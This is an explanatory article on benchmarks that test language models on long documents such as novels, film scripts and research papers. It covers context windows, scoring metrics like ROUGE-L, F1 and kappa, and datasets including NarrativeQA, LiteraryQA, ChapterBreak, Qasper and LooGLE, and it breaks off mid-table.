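# Long-document benchmarks: testing language models on whole books, scripts and research papers

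## What a long-document benchmark is

A long-document benchmark is a standard test of how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, understands a text as long as a research paper, a film script or a novel. It consists of real documents, questions or tasks about them, the answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and a rule for scoring a model's output. Every model gets the same documents and scoring rule, so researchers can compare models and track progress over the years.

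### Tokens, context windows and books that do not fit

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a short word such as "cat", while a long word takes up several. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. In *NovelQA*, a benchmark of questions about English novels, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) equate 50,000 words with about 67,000 tokens, or three quarters of a word per token. The table below applies their rate to some familiar lengths. Token counts are approximate because developers split words in different ways. By Google's range, 50,000 words could be anywhere from 62,500 to 83,000 tokens.

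| Document | Words | Tokens | Share of a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 8,000 | 11,000 | 1% |
| Film script | 25,000 | 34,000 | 3% |
| Shortest novels in NovelQA | 50,000 | 67,000 | 7% |
| Mid-length novel | 100,000 | 134,000 | 13% |
| *War and Peace* in English | about 580,000 | 777,000 | 78% |

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The instructions, document and question must all fit in it, and in many current models so must the answer. At the end of 2026, the leading developers' windows hold about a million tokens. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November list 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for each of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. Anthropic's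 *Claude Fable 5.1* overview lists one million for that model, which was released on September 1. Models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have reached the same size. The window can also depend on how a person accesses the model. Subscribers who chat with the older Claude Fable 5 have 500,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

*War and Peace* now fits in a context window with room for questions, but two years earlier many ordinary novels did not. The documents in NovelQA average more than 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4, one of the models in its first round of tests, could take only 128,000. Wang and colleagues therefore used truncation, cutting the end off long documents so that the rest fit the window. As a result, the text GPT-4 received did not contain the answer to a question about the last chapter of a long novel. Scores from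 that period can mix cases where the model misread a passage with cases where it never received the passage.

A large advertised context window did not guarantee that a model could use all of it. Wang and colleagues tested several open models with advertised windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens on inputs above 100,000 tokens. Some ran out of memory. Others imitated the novel or kept writing without answering the question, though most of these behaved normally once the input dropped below 50,000 tokens.

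Full-context reading puts the whole document into the model's context window, with no search step. In retrieval, the alternative, a search program divides the document into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and gives the model only the best few. According to Google's *Long context* guide, developers adopted retrieval quickly because context windows were small. In agentic retrieval, the model runs the searches itself, reads the results, searches again with different words, and decides when to stop.

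Retrieval is still used, even with million-token context windows, partly because having a model read a long text is expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's newest Fable model, so one pass through a 134,000-token novel costs about $1.07. A later pass costs about 3 cents if the provider has cached the processed text. Wang and colleagues also worried about cost in 2024, and had each model answer all the questions about a book in a single session.

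### One test item from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark contains an invented 100,000-word novel, *The Harbour Clock*. In chapter 2, a girl named Ilse hides a brass key in the kitchen clock. In chapter 9, she hides an iron key in the kitchen stove. In chapter 31, on the night of a storm, somebody opens the harbour gate with the brass key, and the narrator does not mention the clock again.

An annotator, whom the makers pay to write questions, reads the book and writes, "Where had Ilse hidden the key that opened the harbour gate?" The annotator also writes a reference answer, "inside the kitchen clock", which the makers treat as correct. Many benchmarks also store the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. Here, those are the passage in chapter 2 where Ilse hides the brass key and the one in chapter 31 where the key opens the gate. This is a multi-hop question because the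 answer combines evidence from several places. Its evidence span, the distance between the first and last supporting passages, is most of the book.

The tester gives the model the novel and the question, and the model replies "in the clock in the kitchen". Any human marker would accept that. With retrieval, the outcome would depend on the search. The words "key", "harbour" and "gate" lead to chapter 31, but nothing in the question points to the clock, so a single search could easily miss chapter 2. A model that searches repeatedly could read chapter 31, find that the key was brass, and then search for "brass key".

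If the novel were *Les Misérables*, a model could also answer from memory without using the text provided, because the book and much writing about it are in models' training data. Researchers call this overlap between training data and test material contamination. To find out how much a model already knows, they run a closed-book test, asking the same questions without the document.

### The forms a task can take

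The question about Ilse's key is open-ended, so the model has to compose an answer. It becomes multiple choice if the tester adds options, such as the clock, the stove, the boathouse and a coat pocket. Good wrong options are hard to write. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 produce three for each question, then rewrote by hand any that came too close to the right answer. Options also make the task easier. In their first tests, every model scored higher with four choices than with open answers to the same questions, partly because of lucky guesses. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses blindly at the rest will score, on average, 50% plus a quarter of the other 50%, or 62.5%.

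In other benchmarks, the model has to decide whether claims about the document are true or false, such as "Ilse hid the key that opened the harbour gate in the kitchen stove." The answers are easy to mark, but random guessing would get half of them right on average. A stricter rule pairs each false claim with a true one about the same event and gives credit only when the model judges both correctly, which lowers the average score from guessing to 25%.

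In a masked-name task, the tester blanks out a character's name, such as the one above a speech in a film script, and the model has to work out who it is from what the character knows, wants and sounds like. The script already contains the answer, so a program can produce thousands of these questions without anyone reading it.

Summaries are the hardest to mark, because two good summaries of one novel may share few sentences. Some benchmarks compare the model's summary with one that a person wrote. Others check its faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports every claim in it. If a summary of *The Harbour Clock* contains 20 claims and the novel supports 18, then 90% of its claims pass, but the summary as a whole is not faithful. Checking faithfulness doesn't detect omissions, so a summary consisting only of "Ilse hides a key" would pass.

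### Scoring methods

Scoring multiple-choice, true-or-false and masked-name items usually only requires counting the correct answers. Free-text answers are harder to score because they require a rule for deciding when different words mean the same thing, and the older rules are crude.

Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Usually, a program first converts both answers to lowercase and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For example, if this leaves "inside kitchen clock" as the reference and "in clock in kitchen" as the model's answer, the model gets 0 even though its answer is correct.

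Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Two words match, "kitchen" and "clock". The answer has four words and the reference three, so P = 2/4, R = 2/3 and F1 = 0.57. Suppose another model confuses the two keys and answers "inside the kitchen stove". Without the article, two of its three words match, so P and R are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67, which is higher than the right answer's score.

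ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries, takes word order into account by using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the model's text, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and a common version combines the two with the F1 formula. Suppose the reference is "Ilse hides the key before the storm" and the model's sentence is "Before the storm Ilse hides the key". Each has seven words, and the longest common subsequence is "Ilse hides the key", which has four. ROUGE-L is therefore 4/7, or 0.57, although the sentences mean the same thing. "Ilse hides the key after the storm" is false, but it shares a six-word subsequence with the reference and scores 6/7, or 0.86.

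Examples this short exaggerate the problem, and over thousands of answers, scores on these measures do tend to rise as models improve. But the measures can't separate paraphrases from mistakes, and modern models paraphrase often. Many benchmark makers therefore use a model judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. It would very probably accept "in the clock in the kitchen" and reject the answer that names the stove.

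A judge can err too, so careful makers have people mark a sample of the same answers and measure the agreement. Raw agreement can mislead. If a person accepts 90 answers out of 100, a judge that accepts everything will agree with that person 90% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model judge each accept 60 out of 100 answers, and they agree on 90. By chance alone, both would accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the answers and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.79. The judge that accepts everything has a chance agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.

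Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and compared its verdicts with those of two human markers on 800 answers. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was high at 0.89. It was highest on GPT-4's own answers, at 0.94, which suggests that GPT-4 was not lenient towards them. The check covered short answers about novels that the markers knew well, so it does not show that a model can judge a summary of a whole book, where every claim may need checking against hundreds of pages.

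### Needles in haystacks, and evidence lost in the middle

Much of what people know about long inputs comes from a simpler kind of test, the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the engineer Greg Kamradt made popular in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long filler text (the haystack) and asks the model to repeat what it said. The needle might be "The harbour master's secret number is 48,213", placed among essays about business. The tester then varies the needle's depth and the haystack's length, and plots where the model succeeds. The test is synthetic, meaning that a program can generate it by rule. It costs almost nothing, works at any length and leaves no doubt about the right answer. However, Wang and colleagues object that finding a planted sentence is far from the mix of abilities that real questions about a long text require.

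Tests that move a fact around in this way showed that models tend to miss evidence in the middle of the input while using evidence near the beginning or end. This weakness is known as "lost in the middle", after *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Nelson Liu and colleagues. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), Liu's group placed the one document that contained the answer at different positions among distractor documents. They also had models look up the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. Accuracy was highest when the evidence was at the beginning or end, and no model did equally well at every position.

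Later measurements only partly match that pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens, with needles at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best with needles near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with a needle in the middle than with one at the start. Wang and colleagues tested models on novels and found the original pattern in three of them, but only in books of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens. In longer books, accuracy fell towards the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few texts of that length in training. Truncation must explain part of the decline for GPT-4, which never received the last chapters of the longest books, but models with 200,000-token windows also did worse on evidence beyond the first 100,000 tokens.

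*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes models' weakness in the middle of long texts to training that gives them too little reason to treat every position as important. Its remedy was to train a small open model, Mistral-7B, on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The trained model lost much less of the information in the middle. If training is the cause, the weak spot may move or disappear between generations of models, so the curves measured in 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to where a model of late 2026 will fail.

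## NarrativeQA and ChapterBreak: story questions and choosing the next chapter

NarrativeQA (2017) was the first large benchmark of questions about whole books and film scripts. In ChapterBreak (2022), a model reads part of a story up to the end of a chapter and has to pick the true opening of the next chapter from six candidates. Nobody had to read a whole book to write items for either benchmark, which saved a great deal of money but limited what the two can measure.

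### Why NarrativeQA's questions came from plot summaries

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, wanted questions that readers could not answer from a single sentence of the text. In many earlier datasets, annotators wrote questions while looking at a short passage, and the answer was a few words of that passage. A program could often find it by looking for the words nearest to those in the question, without following the text. Kočiský and colleagues suspected that annotators asked about individual sentences because they had the passage in front of them.

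Their annotators therefore never saw the stories. The team took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and film scripts from several websites, and matched each one with its plot summary on Wikipedia. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site read a summary, typically about 650 words long, and wrote ten questions and answers. They had to imagine they were testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. The site stopped them from copying text, and the instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions. Other workers then answered the same questions from the summary to provide a second reference answer, and judged only 2.3% unanswerable.

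NarrativeQA contains 46,765 questions about roughly 1,570 stories, half of them books and half film scripts. The test portion has 355 stories and 10,557 questions. According to *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), the stories average 62,000 words, or about 83,000 tokens, and the longest is several times that. The answers average under five words. The dataset would have included more stories if more of them had had a usable summary.

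### What the summaries did to the questions

One sentence of a summary can cover events that are far apart in the story. For the film *Jacob's Ladder*, an annotator asked which injury kills Jacob. An attacker bayonets him early in the script, but only a field hospital scene at the end reveals that he died of the wound. *ReadTwice* (2021), which presents a model for very long documents, also credits NarrativeQA with encouraging questions that need information from distant parts of the text, because annotators wrote them from summaries.

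Summaries also state facts that the story only implies. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?" The summary says that Dana has had a son, Oscar. A reader of the script has to infer the relationship from a scene in which Dana is pushing a buggy and a man who has been making faces at the baby tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there."

*TVShowGuess* (2022), which introduces a benchmark on recognising characters in television scripts, argues that questions written from a plot summary need little reasoning because the story contains explicit evidence for the answers, though some require linking a broad description to the detailed events it covers. Kočiský and colleagues' close look at three films partly supports this. Most questions required reading at least several paragraphs, but only some required passages from different parts of the script. NarrativeQA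 can therefore contain questions like the *Jacob's Ladder* example, but they are not typical. Summaries also leave out most of a book's small details, so the benchmark hardly tests them. A model that has memorised the Wikipedia article may not need the book.

The models of 2017 could not handle the difference in wording between summary and story. None could process a whole book, so the team retrieved the best-matching 200-word passages and gave them to small neural networks. One network, which answered by copying a stretch of text, had a ROUGE-L score of 36.3 out of 100 when given the summaries and 6.2 when given passages from the stories. The best score on the stories was 14.0, barely above the 13.2 of a network given only the question.

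Kočiský and colleagues calculated the human comparison score of 57.0 by scoring one annotator's answer against the other's. Both annotators had worked from the summary, not the full book. The score also shows how harsh ROUGE-L is, since two people answering the same question from the same 650 words, mostly correctly, got little more than half the maximum score.

Later NarrativeQA scores are not always based on whole stories either. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tasks, used the plot summaries instead of the long documents. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), a study of storing documents in a model's weights, used the stories themselves, but only 40 of them, each between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, and still scored the answers with ROUGE-L.

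### LiteraryQA: repairing the questions and testing the metrics

Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, asked whether low scores on NarrativeQA came from hard questions, faulty data or bad metrics. They reviewed the test set and kept only prose fiction, removing more material for this reason than for any fault.

| Step | Stories left | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original NarrativeQA test set | 355 | 10,557 |
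| Without film scripts | 177 | 5,350 |
| Without stage plays | 157 | 4,777 |
| Without non-narrative texts | 146 | 4,543 |
| Without books paired with the wrong summary | 138 | 4,223 |
| Without duplicates and doubtful repairs (LiteraryQA) | 138 | 3,785 |

The eight mismatched books were the worst fault, because their 320 questions were about a different text from the one the model received. The team also removed about 3,000 tokens per book of web formatting, licence notices and other material that was not part of the stories.

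They then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, compare every remaining question and answer with the summary and rewrite the faulty ones. One question asked why a new ship was brought in from Liverpool, but the summary said a new crew was brought in. Another asked how Zuleika, the heroine of a novel set in Oxford, chose to leave the city, and one of its reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students." Haiku changed 1,608 items, or 38%, but many of the changes only rephrased acceptable wording. Two of the researchers spent about 30 hours each checking 583 items by hand. One accepted 80% of the original questions and the other 85%.

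The two checkers approved at least 95% of the results when Haiku had rewritten only the question or only an answer, but 65% when it had rewritten both. The team therefore dropped all 308 items in which both had been rewritten.

To test the metrics, Bonomo and colleagues took 500 questions from each version of the benchmark and collected answers from seven models. Two of the researchers graded every answer from 1 to 5. The team then compared each metric's ranking of the seven models with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau:

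tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Seven models form 21 pairs. If a metric and the human graders agree on the order of 15 pairs and disagree on 6, tau is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43. If they agree on 11 and disagree on 10, tau is 0.05, about what a random ordering would give.

| Metric | Tau on NarrativeQA | Tau on LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.06 |
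| Word-overlap F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, from a neural network) | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| METEOR (word overlap that also counts synonyms and word stems) | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Judge: Prometheus 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Judge: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Prometheus 2, also given the summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also given the summary | 0.58 | 0.52 |
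| GPT-4.1, also given the summary | 0.51 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-L, which many NarrativeQA papers had relied on, was almost useless for predicting which model people would prefer. NExtLong-8B, a small open model, had the highest ROUGE-L of the seven models, at 41.6. The Prometheus 2 judge ranked it last and ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku first, although Haiku's ROUGE-L was only 25.3. Part of the reason is that ROUGE-L and F1 gave low scores to answers much longer or shorter than the reference answer. Judges did better when they were also given the summary, because they could then accept correct answers that the annotators had not thought of.

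These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only seven models. The best, 0.69, has a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.98, so the table is good evidence against ROUGE-L but weak evidence about which judge to choose. The repairs did not help every judge. GPT-4.1 agreed slightly less with people on the repaired questions when it saw only the reference answers, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it saw the summary.

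Using Haiku as the editor may have introduced a bias too. On the same 138 books, Haiku's own ROUGE-L rose from 21.7 to 25.3 after the repairs, while that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rose only from 22.9 to 23.0, possibly because the new reference answers resemble Haiku's wording. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Scores from 2026 appear below in the discussion of the SagaScale benchmark.

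### How ChapterBreak works

In *ChapterBreak*, Sun, Thai and Iyyer (2022) wanted a better test for models designed to read long inputs. Developers usually evaluated such models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next word of a text. A perplexity of 70 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely words, so lower is better. But previous experiments had shown that the models relied mostly on the last 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and that altering earlier text made little difference to their predictions.

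Their alternative is a form of suffix identification, in which a model sees the beginning of a text, the prefix, and must pick the passage that follows it, the suffix, from among several decoys. Suppose one item comes from the end of chapter 30 of *The Harbour Clock*. A program takes up to 8,000 tokens before the chapter break as the prefix. It then extracts the first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of chapter 31 and of each of five later chapters.

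The tester doesn't ask the model anything. For each of the six openings, the model calculates how probable that text is as a continuation of the prefix, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(opening | prefix) = log P(token 1 | prefix) + log P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) + … + log P(token 128 | prefix, tokens 1 to 127)

The model gets the item right if the true opening has the highest probability. Guessing would succeed one time in six, or 16.7%.

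Sun and colleagues removed two easy clues. Models can pick up chapter numbers from a long prefix, so they could choose "Chapter XXXI" after "Chapter XXX" regardless of the story. To prevent this, the researchers gave all six openings the same number. They also took the five wrong openings from the same book as the right one, because otherwise a model could pick the only opening that mentions Ilse. When they tried wrong openings from other books, their best model almost solved the task.

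The break between chapters also matters. Sun and colleagues made similar items from passages that began with a line of dialogue or a phrase such as "because". Their best model got more than 80% of these right with a 256-token prefix, and longer prefixes hardly helped. At chapter breaks, its accuracy started much lower and improved steadily as the prefix grew.

ChapterBreak uses an example from Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* to show how a long prefix can help. Chapter 3 ends with Billy Pilgrim travelling in time from a prison train in 1944 to the night in 1967 when a flying saucer kidnaps him. Chapter 4 begins with Billy, aged forty-four, unable to sleep on his daughter's wedding night. One of the wrong openings, about slow trains that smell of coal smoke, fits the scene on the preceding pages better. The clue to the correct opening, that Billy was forty-four in 1967, appears about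 3,000 words earlier.

One part of ChapterBreak contains 241 examples from 17 books in PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. The other contains 7,355 examples from 1,202 works of fan fiction on the website Archive of Our Own. Sun and colleagues included the fan fiction partly because none of the models they tested had trained on it.

ChapterBreak also reports hand annotations of 300 of the fan-fiction chapter breaks. The location changed in 68% of them and the main character or point of view in 36%. In 62% the story continued within a day, in 29% it jumped further ahead, in 6% it went back to follow a parallel thread, and in 2% it moved to a flashback.

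### Results, and the model trained for the task

| Model | Longest input (tokens) | PG-19 | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 17% | 17% |
| Routing Transformer | 8,000 | 22% | 24% |
| Local Transformer | 8,000 | 25% | 24% |
| BigBird | 4,000 | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-3 (200 examples in all) | 2,000 | 36% | 28% |
| SuffixLM | 10,000 | 52% | 41% |

The three models designed for long inputs, the Routing Transformer, the Local Transformer and BigBird, did about as well as GPT-2, which could process only the last 1,000 tokens. The small differences between their scores mean little because, with 241 examples, a score near 25% has a standard error of almost three points.

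SuffixLM is a small model that Sun and colleagues trained specifically to recognise continuations. It divides a story into segments of 128 tokens, and a neural network turns each segment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network reads the vectors so far and predicts the next one. SuffixLM then compares its prediction with the vector of each candidate by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Its training minimises a contrastive loss:

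loss = −log [ exp(ẑ · z⁺) / Σ exp(ẑ · z) ]

Here ẑ is the predicted vector, z⁺ is the vector of the true next segment, and the sum runs over the true segment and all the wrong ones. Suppose there are six candidates and the dot product is 3 for the true one and 1 for each of the others. The fraction is then 20.1 / (20.1 + 5 × 2.7), or 0.60, and the loss is 0.52. If all six had the same dot product, the fraction would be 1/6 and the loss 1.79. To lower its loss, SuffixLM has to score the true segment higher than the wrong ones.

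SuffixLM also made much better use of distant text. With extra training on that genre, its accuracy on fan fiction was 31% with a 256-token prefix and 46% with 8,000 tokens. The Routing Transformer gained about 1.4 points over the same range. So the longer prefixes contained useful information that the other models were not using.

### Why perplexity did not predict accuracy

The Routing Transformer had a lower perplexity than GPT-2 on the true openings, 72.3 against 78.2, but its accuracy was no better. Perplexity is an average over every word of the true opening, and a model can predict most of those words from the sentence they are in. The wrong openings are not part of the calculation. A model that gets better at predicting old-fashioned prose in general will give all six openings a higher probability, which lowers its perplexity without changing which opening it ranks highest.

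Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RankGen*, found that the scoring rule had a large effect too. An opening made of common phrases is fairly probable after any prefix, so it can beat the true opening without having anything to do with the story. One remedy is to subtract the probability that the opening has on its own:

score = log P(opening | prefix) − log P(opening)

On the PG-19 part, changing the scoring rule raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 from 20.3% to 38.2%. The model and its input stayed the same, so some of the low scores in the original table probably reflect the scoring rule more than the models' ability to follow a story.

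### Does it need the whole prefix?

RankGen scores continuations in much the same way as SuffixLM but has about 14 times as many parameters. It can read only short passages, so Krishna and colleagues gave it the last 256 tokens (less than a page) before each chapter break. Its best version got 64.3% on PG-19 and 39.5% on fan fiction. On PG-19 it beat SuffixLM, which Sun and colleagues had called an upper bound, by 12 points with a small fraction of the text.

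An even simpler method, choosing the opening that shared the most words with those 256 tokens, scored 37.3% on PG-19 and 28.7% on fan fiction, slightly above GPT-3's original scores. Taking the wrong openings from the same book evidently did not remove all the clues, since neighbouring chapters are more likely to mention the same people and places. SuffixLM's improvement with longer prefixes shows that ChapterBreak can reward long-range reading, but a high score on the PG-19 part does not prove that a model used distant text.

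ChapterBreak needs no written questions, reference answers or judge, so a program can produce thousands of items from any book with chapters. But nobody has checked whether a careful reader could answer each item. Authors often begin a chapter with something unexpected, which a reader could not predict even from close attention to the previous chapters. Every model failed on 89 of the 300 annotated breaks. The location changed in 64% of those 89, slightly less than in the whole sample, although Sun and colleagues say that changes of location were especially hard.

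A human score would show how many items are solvable, but Sun and colleagues did not measure one, because they could not afford to have people read such long prefixes and could not check that they did. Krishna and colleagues tested people on an easier task, choosing between the true continuation of a 256-token passage and one other passage from the same book, and estimated human accuracy at 94.5%. But those passages did not stop at chapter breaks and each item had only one wrong option, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would do on ChapterBreak.

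*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) says that about 60% of ChapterBreak items have no solution, but gives no source. If that were right, a reader who solved every solvable item and guessed among the six options on the others would score 40% plus a sixth of 60%, or 50%. RankGen scored 64.3% on PG-19, so the estimate is too high for that part of the benchmark. It could still be right for fan fiction, where the highest score is SuffixLM's 46%.

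Castillo-Bolado and colleagues used the fan-fiction part of ChapterBreak in a test of memory in long conversations. They tried to solve items themselves, found some nearly impossible, and kept four that they were sure had an answer. Some openings still included their chapter numbers, which gave the answer away, although no model seemed to use them. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but four items are too few to judge how well they would do on ChapterBreak as a whole.

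No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the full ChapterBreak benchmark. One obstacle is that the original method needs the probability the model assigns to a text the tester supplies, which commercial chat services generally do not report. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model the six openings as numbered options and asking it to choose one by number, which would work with any current model.

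In more recent research, models write the next chapter instead of recognising it. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote next chapters after different kinds of training, and people compared them on plot, characters, language and other qualities. A chapter can do well without resembling the author's own, so it is no longer a problem if the original opens unpredictably, but every comparison needs a human reader.

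## Qasper and LooGLE: research papers, encyclopaedia articles and scripts

NarrativeQA's annotators wrote questions whose answers they had just read in a plot summary. Qasper (2021), a benchmark about research papers, uses questions from people who didn't yet know the answers, as is usually the case when someone consults a document. For LooGLE (2023), annotators read a whole encyclopaedia article or script and then wrote questions whose evidence was thousands of words apart.

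### Qasper: questions from people who had not read the paper

Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, recruited graduate students and freelancers who regularly read papers on natural language processing. Twenty-five of them wrote questions after seeing only a paper's title and abstract. They had to ask for something that the abstract left out but the full text probably contained. They could look for papers on topics that interested them, and 94% of the abstracts were new to them. Another group of 51 people read the full papers and answered the questions.

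Like NarrativeQA's annotators, the question writers could not borrow wording from the passage with the answer. They also could not be sure that an answer existed. One asked "What language are the captions in?" about a paper that did not mention the language. Questions like this test whether a model will respond that the text has no answer.

For each question, the answerer decided whether the paper contained an answer, marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that supported it, and gave a short answer. Answers are extractive (copied from the paper), abstractive (in the answerer's own words), "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". Qasper has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers. Many questions have several answers, and *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022), which tests a question-answering system on Qasper, counts 7,993 answers. Among answerable questions with evidence only in the text,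 55.5% of the answers draw on more than one paragraph.

Dasigi and colleagues trained a small model that could take in 16,000 tokens, enough to fit 99% of the papers in full. Its answers got a word-overlap F1 of 33.6 out of 100, counting the best match when a question had several reference answers. People got 60.9 when the researchers scored each person's answer against the others' answers to the same question. They call the human score a lower bound, partly because each person had fewer reference answers to match than the model did.

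The model got even less from the papers than the 27-point gap suggests. A version that received only the question scored 22.5, mostly from yes-or-no and unanswerable questions, where a guess is often right. Adding the introduction raised the score to 24.1, using the full text raised it to 32.8, and extra training in picking out evidence brought it to 33.6. Finding the right paragraphs was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers supplied the evidence, the small model reached 45.0 and a larger one reached 61.4. Some of that increase, though, came from unanswerable questions, which were easy to identify because they had no evidence attached.

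In *ScholarStack*, the ScholarSeed AI Team (2026) gave full Qasper papers to Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The inputs averaged 5,400 tokens, about half a percent of a million-token context window.

| Answer type | Share of answers | Model of 2021 | People | Qwen3.8-Max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 52% | 30.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 |
| Abstractive | 24% | 15.0 | 39.7 | 27.0 |
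| Yes or no | 14% | 68.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| Unanswerable | 10% | 45.0 | 69.4 | 92.0 |
| All | 100% | 33.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Qwen3.8-Max beat the human score overall, but this doesn't show that it reads papers better than people do. The human score is a lower bound, and Qwen3.8-Max was worse than people at identifying the evidence paragraphs, with an F1 of 60.2 against 71.6. Word-overlap F1 penalises paraphrases, which may explain some of the model's low score on abstractive answers. Paraphrasing is less likely to explain its score on yes-or-no questions, which was barely higher than the 2021 model's. Qasper's papers and answers have also been public since 2021, so they may be in Qwen3.8-Max's training data.

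### Newer questions about full papers

Several later benchmarks get their questions from peer review, in which other researchers criticise a paper before publication. Reviewers are experts who have read the whole paper and have a reason to ask. PeerQA (2025) has 579 such questions about 208 papers. In the tests reported in *ScholarStack*, the inputs averaged 12,600 tokens, more than twice as long as Qasper's. Qwen3.8-Max correctly judged whether the paper contained an answer for 72% of the questions labelled answerable or unanswerable. Its written answers got a ROUGE-L of only 15.5, but an older model given the evidence people had marked got 15.0. ROUGE-L was nearly useless for ranking models on NarrativeQA, and scores this close together don't help much in comparing models here either.

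Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used peer review on a larger scale in *RPC-Bench*. They collected reviews of computer science papers, mostly on AI, together with the authors' replies. GPT-4o split each exchange into single comments and replies, and two other models rewrote these as questions and answers. People checked the questions in the validation and test sets, spending five to six minutes on each, and made sure the final version of the paper contained the answer. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers. Authors know their own papers well, which makes their replies useful as reference answers, but they also have an interest in defending their work.

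Language models graded the written answers for correctness, completeness and conciseness. GPT-5 did best, scoring 68.2% on correctness and completeness combined. Chen and colleagues also multiply this score by GPT-5's conciseness score of 54.9% to get 37.5%, so the lower figure reflects long-windedness as well as misunderstanding. Giving GPT-5 images of the pages instead of the text lowered its combined score for correctness and completeness to 57.1%.

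The questions in *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the routine work of research. Experts wrote the 124 questions based on 116 papers in five scientific fields. A model might have to find the table that supports a claim, check a table for errors or combine results from several papers. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored highest, with 62.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.0 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 59.9. When asked to list the metrics in one section of a paper, Opus 5 found all four but added two from outside the section. When it checked a table with planted errors, it caught two and missed another.

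These scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues removed every candidate question that four strong models all answered perfectly. The benchmark therefore shows where mid-2026 models still fail, but not how often they would fail on a researcher's ordinary questions. The filter also disadvantages the four screening models, because it removed only questions they got right. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the four, scored 53.4, and some of the nine-point gap between it and Opus 5 may come from the filter.

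Having experts write or check questions limits the size and range of these benchmarks. *ResearchQA* (2026), which names Qasper as its most direct predecessor, uses questions written by a language model and covers eight fields.

### LooGLE's documents and tasks

Most papers in Qasper are short enough for a model to read whole easily. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted longer texts for LooGLE, the benchmark they present in *Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?*, so they kept only those above 10,000 words. They chose documents from 2022 or later to avoid texts that the models of 2023 had trained on. LooGLE has 776 documents and 6,448 test items. Li and colleagues considered including books, but most of the suitable ones were not free to use.

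| Source | Documents | Average words | Average tokens | Tasks (number of items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
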